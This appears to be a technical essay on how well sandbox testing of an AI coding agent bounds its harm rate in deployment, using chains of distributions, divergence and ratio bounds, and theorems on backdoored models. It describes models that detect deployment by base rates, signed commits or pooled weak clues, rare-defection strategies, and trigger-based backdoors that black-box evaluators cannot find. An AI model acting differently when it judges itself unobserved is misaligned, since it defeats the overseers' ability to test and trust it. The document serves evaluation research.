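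Repeating the sandbox tests after an edit may not reveal the problem. Su and colleagues also added a malicious instruction to the system prompt that took effect only when a trigger word appeared. The altered system made the same decision as the original on every ordinary task but produced harmful outputs on 81% of 58 prompts containing the trigger. Comparing cryptographic fingerprints of the components with a declared list exposed this change immediately, but it missed the new temperature because temperature was not on the list.

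Some changes come with normal use. As one reply to *Deployment Awareness Matters More Than Evaluation Awareness* notes, developers could use sessions from deployment to update the same model while it is running. Each update creates a new M, and the chain does not cover the difference between the old model and the new one. The evaluator could move some components, such as the system prompt, out of M and into the situation x. But if every company session opens with a prompt that no sandbox session contains, a distinguisher can use that prompt to tell the two ends of the chain apart every time. The link advantages then add up to at least 1, and the bound rules out nothing. The simplest remedy is to test the agent with the prompts, tools and settings that the company will use.

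### What the chain adds to direct testing

If the developer can sample an intermediate distribution and safely run M on it, the links leading up to it are unnecessary. Suppose D_3 in the five-link chain is the sandbox loaded with a copy of the company's code. The developer runs the agent there, applies J and finds a harm rate of 0.2%. Only the last two links add to this rate, so the bound on deployment is 0.002 + 2 × 0.002 = 0.006, or 0.6%. The chain should therefore start at the last distribution on which the developer can both run and judge the model.

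Direct testing also needs far less data. By Kaur's calculation, a model with a harm rate of 0.1% has less than a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 independent prompts without a harmful output. Measuring a classifier's advantage to within 0.001 takes about 1.9 million samples from each distribution, if the classifier answers 1 about half the time, and the result applies only to that classifier. Kaur's figure assumes independent prompts, but direct testing would still need far less data if the prompts were moderately correlated. For example, if the prompts come in groups of ten from a shared template, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, 3,000 of them give about as much information as 1,600 independent ones.

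*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* tests a candidate model directly by running it in simulated deployments and observing what it does. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) formalises a similar comparison. An auditor presents similar tasks in test-like and deployment-like contexts, varying cues such as benchmark-style formatting, and measures how far the model's responses shift. For a yes-or-no property such as J's mark, the absolute value of the average shift is the composite's own advantage between the two sets of contexts. The auditor measures this by running the model and needs no claim about other distinguishers. However, the auditor also builds the deployment-like contexts, so the measurement does not cover the link from those contexts to real use.

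For that remaining link, the developer cannot run M in the company's real repositories to see what happens, because the agent's mistakes would do real damage. The chain lets the developer compare situations instead, which is safer. The company may have thousands of recorded sessions by its own engineers or by an earlier agent, and a distinguisher can read them without touching the database. The company could even run the comparison on its own machines and share only the result. The bound doesn't require running J on D_k, though J must be well defined there. *The safe-to-dangerous shift is a fundamental problem for eval realism* similarly argues that alignment tests are reassuring only to the extent that the model cannot reliably distinguish them from deployment.

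A chain can also help when the developer can observe the model's behaviour but lacks the resources to judge it. If each security audit takes two days, the developer might run 200 in the sandbox and none in deployment, then use the chain to extend the audited rate to deployment. This works only if an auditor could, in principle, reach the same kind of verdict on a deployment session. If the audit instead relies on a list of vulnerabilities that the evaluator planted in the sandbox, the chain proves nothing about deployment, because no such list exists for the company's repositories and this J is undefined there.

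A chain might also be worth having when a developer evaluates many models. A direct test on the intermediate distribution covers only one model, so a developer who released ten models a year would have to run it ten times. A bound on every distinguisher within a budget covers every model that fits the budget, so the developer could reuse the links and measure only each model's harm rate in the sandbox. But such a bound requires a proof or a well-supported hardness assumption, and nobody seems to have either for coding sandboxes. Experiments with particular classifiers do not establish one. For now, the chain is useful mainly on links where the developer cannot observe or judge the behaviour, and its premises are also hardest to check on those links.

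### A bound in terms of information

We can also express the same idea using mutual information, without mentioning distinguishers. Let R be the setting, test or deployment, let Z be everything the agent observes, and let A be its action. The mutual information I(A; R) measures how much learning A reduces uncertainty about R on average. It is zero if A and R are independent. If test and deployment are equally likely, it is at most ln 2, or about 0.69 nats.

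Santos-Grueiro assumes that the agent can learn about the setting only through what it observes. A standard theorem, the data processing inequality, then says that

I(A; R) ≤ I(Z; R).

An agent's actions can reveal no more about the setting than its observations do. If the observations contain no information about the setting, the agent cannot act differently in the two settings, however capable it is.

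To turn information into a gap in behaviour, take the distributions of actions in test and deployment and mix them in equal parts. If their total variation distance is d, each lies at distance d/2 from the mixture. Pinsker's inequality says that the relative entropy between two distributions, a measure of how poorly one predicts samples from the other, is at least twice the square of their distance. Here that is 2(d/2)² = d²/2. With equally likely settings, I(A; R) is the average of the two relative entropies, so it is also at least d²/2, and d is at most √(2·I(A; R)). For a loss between 0 and B, Santos-Grueiro concludes that the expected losses in test and deployment differ by at most

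B·√(2·I(Z; R)).

With J's marks as the loss, B is 1 and the bound limits the gap between h(D_0) and h(D_k).

Santos-Grueiro's theorem allows any fixed probabilities for the two settings, but the square-root step in its proof requires them to be equal. Suppose only one session in 1,000 is a test and the agent can always tell which it is in. There is very little uncertainty about R, so the mutual information is only about 0.008 nats, and the formula would cap the gap at about 13 percentage points. But the agent could behave perfectly in every test and do harm in every real session, which is a gap of 100 points. This is easily fixed by computing the information as if test and deployment were equally likely, whatever their real frequencies.

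The theorem also lets the loss depend on the setting, but the bound can fail when it does. An agent that runs the same deletion command everywhere reveals nothing about R, yet its loss may be 0 in the sandbox and B on a live system. The same problem arose with the judge that had the asset register. Even with a single judge, a coding agent's loss should depend on more than the action, because deleting a table is harmful in one session and what the user asked for in another. It is safer to apply the inequality to J's mark, which depends on both the situation and the output and is still limited by I(Z; R).

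With these repairs the bound is correct, but it is often loose. To guarantee a gap of at most one percentage point, the mutual information has to be below 0.00005 nats. In the earlier example, a sign of real deployment appears in 1% of the company's tasks and never in the sandbox, and the two settings are otherwise identical. The total variation distance limits the gap to 1 percentage point, while the mutual information, about 0.0035 nats, limits it only to 8.3 points. Mutual information also doesn't account for computing limits. If the two settings differ only as pseudorandom strings differ from random ones, the information is close to its maximum of 0.69 nats, and the bound exceeds 1, so it doesn't rule out a gap of any size.

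The information version gives a tighter bound for an agent that remembers many sessions. If 100 sessions are independent once the setting is fixed, their information about the setting is at most 100 times that of one session. The bound scales with the square root of the information, so it grows only tenfold, from 1 percentage point for one session to 10 points for all 100, whereas adding up total variation distances could give 100 points. But the bound requires knowing the information in one session. Santos-Grueiro regards this information as generally intractable for long interaction histories and uses the probe's accuracy as a stand-in, so it is again hard to know what a failed probe means.

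### Base rates

A model might conclude that it is in deployment from base rates alone. If a developer runs 10,000 tests and customers then run 10 million sessions, any given session has a 99.9% probability of being deployment. A model that knows roughly how AI companies work could estimate this without examining its surroundings. It would then seem pointless to make tests and deployment hard to tell apart.

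However, the chain does not require the model to be uncertain. A frozen model has the same estimate of the base rate in testing and deployment, so during every test it is wrongly 99.9% sure that it is deployed. If it sabotages code whenever it is at least 99% sure, it does so in all 10,000 tests and the developer catches it almost at once. *Deployment Awareness*, an earlier version of the essay on that subject, uses a formal model to show why. A policy assigns actions to observations, so two situations that produce the same observation get the same action, or the same probabilities of each action.

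Base rates affect how the model responds to clues. With odds of 1,000 to 1 in favour of deployment, a clue ten times as common in tests still leaves odds of 100 to 1, and the model might ignore it. At even odds, the same clue might be decisive. The bound already allows for this, because ε_i limits the advantage of every distinguisher within the budget, whatever threshold it uses. A model can also combine the base rate with something it observes. If developers do most of their testing before release, a system clock showing a date long after the end of the training data is evidence of deployment. The clock reading is part of x, so if the dates differ between tests and deployment, ε_i has to include that difference.

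The objection now applies only to a model that misbehaves rarely enough to pass its tests but can still do a lot of harm in a much larger deployment, like the coding assistant in the first section. The chain cannot rule out such a model, because its harm rate is the same in testing and deployment. Redwood Research's *Behavioral red-teaming is unlikely to produce clear, strong evidence* points out that this strategy stops working when real opportunities for catastrophe are few compared with the number of tests. If the tests include 10,000 convincing opportunities and deployment offers only ten, a model that acts on each with probability 1 in 10,000 has about a 63% chance of being caught in testing and a 0.1% chance of doing harm in deployment.

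## How errors add up along a chain

The bound on the harm rate adds up the advantages on the links, and that sum is never less than the distance between the two ends of the chain. An evaluator who finds the advantage on one link too large therefore can't get the sum below that distance by splitting the link with another distribution in the middle, even though enough splits can make every link look negligible.

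The triangle inequality, which gave the bound, also implies that splitting a link leaves the sum unchanged or makes it larger. The same holds for the best advantage within a computing budget, provided the budget is the same on every link. A chain can show that two distributions are close when a direct comparison is too hard, but it does not reduce the distance between them.

### A coin whose bias moves from 0 to 1

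Let D_i be one toss of a coin that lands heads with probability i/k. D_0 always lands tails and D_k always lands heads, so a single toss is enough to tell them apart with certainty. Neighbouring coins differ by only 1/k in their probability of heads. If k = 1,000, the advantage on each link is 0.001, half of what the evaluator in the previous section allowed on each of five links. The advantages add up to 1,000 × 0.001 = 1, which is exactly the distance between D_0 and D_k.

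If the judge counts heads as harmful, the harm rate rises from 0 to 1 along this chain. The bound on the rise is also 1, so it can't be any tighter. It's useless here only because the two ends are completely different. No bound smaller than the sum can hold for chains in general, because it would be false for the coin.

The sum equals the distance between the ends whenever each outcome's probability only rises or only falls along the chain. Here the probability of heads only rises and that of tails only falls. The same is true if the evaluator builds each intermediate by mixing the two ends, with 10% of situations from deployment, then 20%, and so on. Each link then has exactly a tenth of the distance between the ends.

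If an outcome becomes more likely along the chain and then less likely again, both changes add to the sum of the links' advantages. Suppose an intermediate distribution uses simulated command outputs in a format that neither the sandbox nor the company uses. A distinguisher can recognise the format every time, so the links on either side of that distribution each have an advantage of 1. The sum would be at least 2 even if the sandbox and the company's repositories were identical.

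### A Gaussian chain

Most chains fall between these two cases. Suppose a coding session can be summarised by one number, such as a realism score, with a Gaussian distribution. The score has a mean of 0 in the sandbox and 3 in the repositories, with a variance of 1 in both. The best distinguisher for two such distributions puts a cutoff halfway between the means. If the means are s apart, the total variation distance is 2Φ(s/2) − 1 and the AUROC is Φ(s/√2), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below z.

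The means of the two end distributions differ by 3, which puts the distance between the distributions at about 0.87. If an evaluator moves the mean in ten equal steps of 0.3, each link has a distance of about 0.12 and an AUROC of about 0.58. Each link looks close to chance, but the ten distances add up to 1.19. Two harm rates can never differ by more than 1, so this bound places no limit on the difference between the ends.

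| Steps | Distance on each link | AUROC on each link | Sum of distances | Sum of KL divergences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.866 | 0.983 | 0.87 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 0.383 | 0.760 | 1.15 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 0.119 | 0.584 | 1.19 | 0.45 |
| 100 | 0.012 | 0.508 | 1.20 | 0.045 |

The sum exceeds 0.87 because scores in the middle become more common along the chain and then less common again. A score of 1.5 is equally likely at both ends, but about three times as likely halfway along. The best cutoff also moves, from 0.15 on the first link to 2.85 on the last, so no single rule is best on every link. A distinguisher that always uses a cutoff of 1.5 has an advantage of only 0.05 on the first link and 0.12 on the fifth. Its ten advantages add up to 0.87, the true distance between the two ends.

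The model and judge together are one such fixed rule. Because the evaluator doesn't know which rule the model follows, they bound each link against every possible distinguisher. The total therefore allows for ten different rules, each the best on its own link. This loosens the bound only modestly in this example, since even a perfect way of adding the errors could not bring it below 0.87.

### KL divergence does not add like a distance

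The last column of the table gives the KL divergence, which is another name for the relative entropy in the previous section. Its sum over the links can be smaller than the divergence between the ends, so the sum is not an upper bound. For two Gaussians with variance 1 and means s apart, the KL divergence is s²/2. The ends have a divergence of 3²/2 = 4.5, but each of the ten links has a divergence of 0.3²/2 = 0.045, so the sum is only 0.45. With 100 steps the sum is 0.045, and adding more steps brings it as close to zero as the evaluator likes.

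When the chain between two fixed distributions is divided into shorter steps, the sum of the KL divergences shrinks because each divergence depends on the square of the step length. With ten times as many steps, each a tenth as long, each step has a hundredth of the divergence, so the sum falls to a tenth. KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality, so this sum does not give an upper bound on the divergence between the ends.

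Treating the summed divergence as a limit leads to false safety claims. An evaluator who put the sum of 0.45 into Pinsker's inequality would conclude that the harm rates at the two ends differ by at most √(0.45/2), or 0.47. With 100 steps, the supposed limit would be 0.15. The true distance between the ends is 0.87, so a model's harm rates could differ by much more than either limit.

The evaluator should convert each link's divergence to a distance before adding. Each of the ten links has a divergence of 0.045, so Pinsker's inequality bounds its total variation distance by 0.15. The sum is 1.5, which is a valid bound but an uninformative one, because total variation distance never exceeds 1. Anyone who reports the links of a chain in nats or bits should also report the sum after conversion, because the distribution can change completely over a long chain even when the divergence at each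 link is tiny.

### Rare harms need a different kind of bound

Suppose the company runs 10 million sessions a year and will tolerate one harmful action per million sessions, or about ten a year. Suppose also that the developer has shown that the rate in the sandbox is one in a million. Five links of 0.002 together add 0.01 to that rate, so the bound allows about 100,000 harmful actions a year, which is 10,000 times what the company will tolerate.

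Keeping the total increase to one in a million would require an advantage of at most 0.0000002 at each of the five links. By the calculation in the previous section, measuring one classifier's advantage to within 0.001 takes about 1.9 million samples from each distribution. The number of samples grows with the inverse square of the margin of error, so measuring the advantage to within 0.0000002 would take about 48 trillion samples from each.

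The alternative is to bound ratios. Suppose that for every event E, the probability of E on D_i is at most e^c times its probability on D_{i−1}. "The judge marks the model's output as harmful" is such an event, once we include the model's own random choices. The harm rate can then grow by at most a factor of e^c on that link, and over the whole chain

h(D_k) ≤ e^(c_1 + … + c_k) · h(D_0).

In a chain of five links with c = 0.2, each link can raise the harm rate by at most about 22%. Together they can multiply it by at most e, so a rate of one in a million becomes at most about 2.7 in a million. *Property Testing for Differential Privacy* (Gilbert and McMillan, 2018) gives the smallest c for a pair of distributions as their max divergence. Unlike KL divergence, max divergence obeys the triangle inequality, so adding intermediate steps cannot bring the sum of the c values below the max divergence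 between the two ends of the chain.

This way of adding is standard in differential privacy, a method for publishing statistics without exposing the people in a database. A program is differentially private if changing one person's record changes the probability of any output by at most a factor of e^c. If the records of a family of five are changed one at a time, the five factors multiply, so the probability changes by at most a factor of e^(5c). Privacy researchers call this result group privacy. The intermediates are the databases in which only some of the five records have been changed.

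A ratio bound can be useful even when the two ends of the chain differ too much for an additive bound to be. If the total factor is e in both directions, the total variation distance between the ends can be as high as 0.46. A classifier might then separate them fairly well, even though the bound on a rare harm is still good. For common harms the additive bound is better. A harm rate of 10% could rise to 27% under the five ratio links, but only to 11% under five additive links of 0.002. The two bounds are equal at a harm rate of about 0.6%.

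*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar limit in a different kind of safety argument. It proposes a system that estimates the probabilities of statements without pursuing goals, and a guardrail that withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm too far above what they would be if the system abstained. Raising the log-odds by 1 multiplies the odds by e, so a probability of one in a million becomes about 2.7 in a million, and 50% becomes 73%. But the limit compares answering with abstaining, so it does not supply a link between a test and a deployment.

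### Why ratio bounds are hard to establish

A ratio bound has to hold for every event, however rare. If a file name appears in one company session in a billion and never in the sandbox, the name adds only one in a billion to the total variation distance, but the ratio of its two probabilities is infinite. A model that did harm exactly when it saw the name would have a harm rate of zero in the sandbox and above zero at the company, so no finite multiple of the sandbox rate could bound the company rate. Gilbert and McMillan point out that, in general, closeness in total variation distance does not imply a bounded ratio.

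A total factor of e means that every situation must be at least 37% as likely in the sandbox as in deployment. Equivalently, D_0 is a mixture that draws 37% of its situations from D_k, so the developer would already be testing the model on the deployment distribution more than a third of the time. A factor of 100 is a weaker condition, but it still requires 1% of the test situations to come from D_k, and the developer would then have to show a harm rate of one in 100 million in testing to promise one in a million in deployment.

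Checking a ratio from samples is also impossible without further assumptions. In *On the (Im)Possibility of Estimating Various Notions of Differential Privacy*, Gorla, Jalouzot and colleagues (2022) prove that no algorithm can estimate the ratio from samples alone, however low the required precision and confidence. For any proposed estimator, they construct distributions whose largest ratio occurs at outcomes so rare that they will almost certainly be missing from the samples.

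It would help if the probability density were smooth, meaning that it cannot change faster than a known rate. An outcome that has never come up would then have to be about as likely as similar outcomes. Gorla and colleagues show that, under this condition, a simple histogram gives an estimate with a guarantee. In one of their experiments, it needed about 400 times fewer samples than their theorem required. However, someone can make the estimate wrong by misstating the smoothness. It is unclear what smoothness would mean for a coding session, where changing one word can switch the session from a staging database to a production one.

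Gilbert and McMillan consider a tester who receives a full description of a program's output distributions but cannot assume that it is correct. Even with this description, the number of samples needed to check a pure ratio bound grows at least in proportion to 1/β, where β is the probability of the rarest outcome. A file name of 20 lowercase letters has about 2 × 10^28 possible values, so β for a whole session is far too small for this test to be practical. They also prove that a test with r samples can work only if r samples are enough to expose every serious violation.

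Having the program's code does not make the ratio easy to bound either. *Reproducibility in Learning* (2022) cites a proof that testing a given program for differential privacy is complete for coNP^#P, a class of problems so hard that an efficient general method would imply P = NP. Privacy engineers usually avoid this problem by adding random noise from a known distribution, such as the Laplace distribution, so that they can prove a bound on the ratio. Nobody adds such noise to a company's repositories, and an agent would probably work badly if they did.

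An evaluator could relax the condition and let it fail on a small amount of probability, δ. The requirement on each link becomes

D_i(E) ≤ e^c · D_{i−1}(E) + δ.

This permits situations that never occur in the sandbox, as long as their total probability is at most δ. But each later link can multiply the δ from earlier links by e^c, so after k links the δ terms add up to δ(1 + e^c + … + e^((k−1)c)), which is at most k·e^(kc)·δ. The factor k is easy to forget, and *Errata to the Complexity of Differential Privacy* (Vadhan, 2017) corrects several applications of group privacy that omitted it.

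With five links, c = 0.2 and δ equal to one in a million, the leftover is about 7.8 in a million. Adding the earlier 2.7 in a million gives a bound of about 10.5 in a million. The relaxed version therefore helps only if δ is well below the tolerated harm rate, which brings back the problem of ruling out very small additive differences. Evaluators could partly avoid this problem by bounding ratios only for the features that affect the model's behaviour, such as the type of task. But they would first have to know which features those are, and they would not know about a hidden trigger.

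### When the factor k is unavoidable

If each of the k links has the same advantage ε, the additive bound is kε. In the coin example, the two ends of the chain differ by that much. In other cases the ends are much closer than kε, and theorists have tried to find out when a proof can drop the factor of k.

A randomised algorithm can run without true randomness if it tries every seed of a pseudorandom generator and takes a majority vote, so shorter seeds save time. For the usual hybrid argument to work on a generator with m output bits, each bit must be unpredictable to within about 1/m. *On Hardness Assumptions Needed for "Extreme High-End" PRGs and Fast Derandomization* (2023) shows that, in the usual constructions, the seed must then have at least 3 log m bits, while the ideal is close to log m. For a million output bits, that means trying about 10^18 seeds instead of about a million.

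Fefferman and colleagues study rows of pairs (x_1, f(x_1)), …, (x_k, f(x_k)), where f maps a string of bits to a one-bit label that is hard to predict. They ask whether anyone can tell the true labels from random ones. If the advantage on one pair is at most ε, the hybrid argument shows that the advantage on the whole row is at most kε.

They show that a proof cannot do much better if it uses only the fact that f is hard. Their counterexample is a function that is easy on a small fraction of its inputs. The label is 0 when the first eight bits of x are all zero, and an extremely hard function sets it otherwise. Only one input in 256 is easy, and a random label would be right on half of those, so the advantage on one pair is about 0.002. But a row of 2,560 pairs contains about ten easy ones. Their true labels are all 0, while random labels would all be 0 less than 1% of the time. Checking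 whether the easy inputs are all labeled 0 therefore gives an advantage above 0.99 on the row.

Weak evidence can also be spread evenly over the pairs. Suppose a distinguisher can guess each true label with 55% accuracy. Its advantage on one pair is 0.05. On 1,000 pairs, its guesses should match about 550 labels if the labels are true and 500 if they are random, and a cutoff at 525 is right about 94% of the time in either case. Fefferman and colleagues remark that any class of distinguishers able to compute a majority can pool weak signals in this way. Any proof that avoids the loss for such a function must therefore rely on the distinguishers being too weak to compute a majority.

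A coding agent can write a script to count weak clues, and a session may well contain hundreds of them. Even if an evaluator has shown that each clue is nearly useless by itself, they still have to allow for an agent that adds them up.

### When a proof can avoid it

Fefferman and colleagues also find a condition under which the factor disappears, which they call resamplability. It requires an efficient random procedure that turns a string and its label into a fresh random pair, keeping a correct label correct and a wrong label wrong, without determining which it is. Parity, which is 1 if a string has an odd number of ones and 0 otherwise, has such a procedure. For example, the string 1011 has the correct label 1. The procedure picks a random string, say 0111, and flips the bits of 1011 wherever the random string has a one, which gives 1100. Because 0111 has parity 1, the procedure also flips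 the label to 0, which is correct for 1100. If the original label had been wrong, the new one would have been wrong too.

The proof goes from one end to the other in a single jump:

1. A row with random labels is a row in which each label is right or wrong by the toss of a coin. If a distinguisher has advantage ε between such rows and fully correct ones, it has at least that advantage for some fixed pattern of right and wrong positions.
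2. Take one pair that is either right or wrong. Put correct pairs in the "right" positions of the pattern, and fresh versions of the given pair in the "wrong" positions.
3. If the given pair is right, the whole row is correct. If it is wrong, the row has exactly the fixed pattern.

The distinguisher's answer on the row therefore separates one right pair from one wrong pair with the full advantage ε, however long the row is. For parity, this lets Fefferman and colleagues handle certain shallow circuits that cannot compute majorities. On inputs of 10,000 bits, the known hardness results and the hybrid argument would cover only about 100 pairs, while the new proof covers far more.

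For coding sessions, the equivalent would be a procedure that takes one session of unknown origin and produces many fresh ones from the same setting. This seems infeasible. Renaming files and variables produces new text, but it can't add a clue that reveals the sandbox if the original session happens to lack one.

A more recent result, from *Pseudorandomness Beating the Hybrid Argument for Insensitive Algorithms* (Doron, Moshkovitz and colleagues, 2026), relies instead on the distinguisher being insensitive to small changes in its random bits. A randomised algorithm is β-insensitive if, for any random string on which it is correct, flipping one randomly chosen bit makes it wrong with probability at most β. One example in the paper is an algorithm that searches a network for a path of a given length by colouring the points at random. If a colouring reveals a path of 5 points in a network of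 1,000, recolouring one random point hides the path at most 0.5% of the time.

The standard proof turns a distinguisher into a predictor for one bit of the generator's output, given the others, with an advantage of only about 1/m. Doron and colleagues build a better predictor from random walks. The predictor knows every bit of a string except one, so it has two candidates for the original. It makes the same random changes to the other bits of both candidates and runs the distinguisher on each candidate after every change. Eventually the walk nears the edge of the set of strings that the distinguisher accepts. There, flipping any one of many bits would change the answer, so there is a good chance that the missing bit is one of them. When the two answers differ, the predictor chooses the candidate that the distinguisher still accepts. Insensitivity keeps wrong guesses rare, because a walk that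 has left the set seldom has a neighbour inside it.

The predictor's advantage is at least 1/16, whatever the length of the string. But the predictor has to run the distinguisher many times, and the algorithm must err on only a tiny fraction of its random strings. The colouring algorithm errs too often to qualify, even though it is insensitive. The theorem also assumes that certain functions are very hard to compute, and it yields weaker objects than full pseudorandom generators. One of these, a hitting set generator, guarantees only that at least one seed leads the algorithm to a correct answer.

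Doron and colleagues do not know whether insensitivity is necessary, but they give an example in which the ordinary argument must lose the factor. Their distinguisher separates the two ends of a chain of m links almost perfectly, yet its advantage on any one link is at most 1,000/m, or 0.001 for a chain of a million links. As with the coin, the large difference between the ends consists entirely of small steps.

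Neither positive result applies to a sandbox and a company's repositories, because both results concern strings computed from a hard function. An evaluator also has less to gain from them than a complexity theorist does. With five links of 0.002 and a sandbox harm rate of 0.1%, removing the factor of five would lower the bound from 1.1% to 0.3%. That would help, but justifying 0.002 for even one link is the harder problem.

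### The number of links and the number of samples

The number of links, k, is easy to confuse with N, the number of samples that a distinguisher sees from one distribution before it answers. Adding intermediate distributions increases k, which usually makes each link narrower but doesn't change the gap between the two ends of the chain. Increasing N widens both the individual links and the gap between the ends.

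Su and colleagues prove two bounds on how many samples it takes to detect whether someone has altered a deployed system. If the average total variation distance between the original and altered systems' outputs is ε, N independent samples give an advantage of at most Nε. On the order of 1/ε² samples are always enough to tell the systems apart reliably, which is roughly 250,000 samples at ε = 0.002.

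How fast the advantage grows between those limits depends on how the two sides differ. Suppose a link has an advantage of 0.002 because a telltale sign appears in 0.2% of the sessions on one side and never on the other. The sign has an 18% chance of appearing at least once in 100 sessions, so the advantage is 0.18, close to the upper limit of 0.2. If the difference is instead a slight shift in a Gaussian score, 100 sessions raise the advantage only to about 0.02. The evaluator cannot tell from a single-session measurement which of these to expect.

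KL divergence adds correctly across independent samples, although it is very misleading across links. One link of the ten-step Gaussian chain has a divergence of 0.045, so 100 samples have a divergence of 4.5, the same as the divergence between the two ends of the chain for one sample. The distances are also equal. Someone who sees 100 scores from one side of a link with an AUROC of 0.58 can tell which side they came from as reliably as someone who sees one score from an end of the chain can tell which end it came from.

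The evaluator therefore has to determine N before measuring anything. If the agent starts each session with no memory of earlier ones, N is 1, even if the company runs 10 million sessions. Training a classifier on a million labelled sessions does not change this, because the classifier still sees only one new session per guess. But if the agent keeps notes between sessions, or can read logs of its earlier work, one sample is the whole series of sessions it can consult. With 100 independent sessions in a series, five links of 0.002 each could add up to 5 × 100 × 0.002 = 1, and the additive bound would rule nothing out.

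Ratio bounds also get weaker over repeated sessions, because the factors multiply across sessions as well as links. If an agent remembers ten independent sessions, and each session has five links with a factor of e^0.2, the total factor is e^10, or about 22,000. A harm that occurs in one out of a million ten-session series during testing could then occur in about 2% of them in deployment.

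## When the model can tell distributions apart and its evaluators cannot

The bounds so far hold for every model if the evaluator measures the total variation distance between adjacent distributions. If the evaluator relies on computational indistinguishability instead, the bounds hold only for models within a stated budget, which must limit both what a model knows and how long it can compute.

Suppose the company's system gives every real session a random 128-bit number and a 128-bit code computed from that number with a single secret key. The sandbox copies the format but fills in random codes. If the company's method is sound, an evaluator who can try 2^40 keys has an advantage of only about 2^−88 in telling the two settings apart. A model that had read the key in a leaked configuration file could do so almost every time by checking the code with one short calculation. The evaluator would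 then report that the gap in harm rates is at most practically zero, when it could be as large as 1.

The total variation distance in this example is almost 1, because only one code in 2^128 is correct for any session number. A bound on that distance would have covered the model with the key, and would also cover stronger future models. But the distance is seldom small for coding sessions, because one reliable clue, such as the format of the company's ticket numbers, brings it close to 1 even if no existing model would notice the clue. Evaluators therefore have a strong reason to settle for a computational claim, but then they have to say which distinguishers it covers.

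Hasan (2026), in *Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation*, states such a claim about whether anyone can tell a small language model from the larger one whose answers it learned to imitate. The claim specifies a distribution of prompts, a number of queries, a computing budget, a class of adversaries and an upper limit on their advantage. In one experiment, a judge model saw two answers to the same prompt and tried to pick the larger model's. Hasan defines advantage as accuracy minus one half, so his figures are doubled here to fit the 0-to-1 scale. The judge's advantage was 0.32 before the imitation training and 0.16 after it. Other adversaries in the class may do better than this judge.

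### The adversary is the model under test

A cryptographer picks a hard problem, then makes the key long enough that the strongest expected adversary falls far short of solving it. In the session-code example, the 2^128 possible keys outnumber the adversary's 2^40 trials by a factor of 2^88, and a longer key would widen that margin.

In a safety evaluation, the adversary is the model, which its developer is trying to make as capable as possible. The model may well be better than the evaluators at noticing something unusual about a session. If so, the evaluators' failure to tell a test from real use is very weak evidence about whether the model can. Each new model makes this problem worse. Evaluators can use some of the model's own ability by fine-tuning it as a classifier, but doing so requires further assumptions.

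Some computationally hard problems can help a model tell deployment from testing. Many open-source developers sign their code changes with a private key, and anyone can check a signature with the matching public key. An evaluator can set a sandbox's clock to any date, so the clock is weak evidence of deployment. But the evaluator can't forge a well-known developer's signature on a change dated next year. An agent that looked for such a change and checked the signature would have a trigger that today's tests are very unlikely to contain. The evaluator can recognise this difference as easily as the agent can but can't remove it, so adding intermediate distributions won't help.

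### What evaluators can miss when they only see outputs

Srivastava proves three limits on evaluators who see only a model's inputs and outputs. Each proof compares a safe model with an unsafe one that behaves identically unless a trigger is present. The trigger appears in a test with probability p_test and in deployment with probability p_dep. The loss gap, L, is the difference in average loss between inputs with a trigger and inputs without one, and it lies between 0 and 1.

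The first limit concerns a passive evaluator, who draws m tests at random and then estimates the loss in deployment. The argument has four steps:

1. On a single test, the two models can differ only if a trigger appears, so the total variation distance between the outputs is at most p_test.
2. With probability (1 − p_test)^m, none of the m tests contains a trigger, and the evaluator's record then looks the same for both models.
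3. The two models' deployment losses differ by at least p_dep·L. An estimate on the wrong side of the midpoint is off by at least half of that.
4. If the two models are equally likely beforehand, any estimate falls on the wrong side with probability at least (1 − p_test)^m / 2.

Multiplying the last two gives the bound. For at least one of the two models, the expected error is at least

(p_dep·L / 4)·(1 − p_test)^m.

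Suppose that p_test is 0.00001, the evaluator runs 10,000 tests, p_dep is 0.5 and the loss gap is 1. The bound is 0.125 × 0.905, or about 0.11. If the loss is the judge's mark, the estimated harm rate is off by at least 11 percentage points on average.

The true figure is about twice as large. If the safe model does no harm, the evaluator's best policy after a clean record is to report a harm rate of about 0.24, and the expected error is then about 0.24 for either model. More tests would eventually help, but the evaluator would need about 300,000 to have a 95% chance of meeting the trigger even once.

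The evaluator can be this wrong only because the two distributions are far apart. The trigger alone distinguishes them with an advantage of almost 0.5. If the evaluator had shown that their total variation distance was at most 0.01, p_dep could be no higher than about 0.01, and the lower bound would fall to about 0.002. A computational bound would give the same protection only if it covered distinguishers that can recognise the trigger, as the model can.

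An evaluator who chooses each input in the light of earlier answers might hope to find the trigger sooner. Srivastava's second theorem shows that this doesn't help against a trigger with no pattern. The unsafe model applies a hidden random function to each input and misbehaves if the result is below a threshold. The function is a polynomial with m random coefficients, which makes its values at any m inputs independent of one another. Earlier answers therefore reveal nothing about the next input, and every query has the same probability, p_test, of setting the model off. The expected error in the worst case is at least

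(p_test·L / 4)·(1 − m·p_test).

With the same numbers, this is only about 0.000002. A patternless trigger is on average as rare in deployment as in testing, so the risk of harm is about one in 100,000 to begin with. The theorem shows that clever querying can't find such a trigger, but not that it can miss a large risk.

### Deployments that hold a secret

For a large risk to stay hidden, the deployment has to supply triggers that the evaluator can't produce. Srivastava's third theorem does this with a trapdoor one-way function f, which is easy to compute but hard to reverse without a secret called the trapdoor. Each input has two parts, x and π, and the model misbehaves if f(π) equals x. In tests, x and π are random n-bit strings, so this happens with probability 2^−n. The deployment system holds the trapdoor, so it can pick any x and work out the matching π. Every real session then contains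 a trigger, so p_dep is 1. Srivastava concludes that no evaluator running in polynomial time can tell this model from a safe one with more than a negligible advantage.

The theorem assumes that the evaluator can't compute f. Otherwise they could choose any π, compute x = f(π) and feed the pair to the model. Srivastava calls this condition essential and thinks it fits a check hidden in the model's weights, but not one that anybody can call as a public service. The evaluator also has no samples from deployment. If they had a single recorded session, they could replay it and see the model misbehave, unless the model also checked that the session was new.

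The proof has a gap, because a function can be hard to reverse in general and still have a few predictable values. The simplest form of RSA encryption, for example, maps 1 to 1 under every key, so an evaluator could trigger the model by trying x = 1 and π = 1. Replacing f with a pseudorandom function, whose values nobody can predict without the key, closes the gap.

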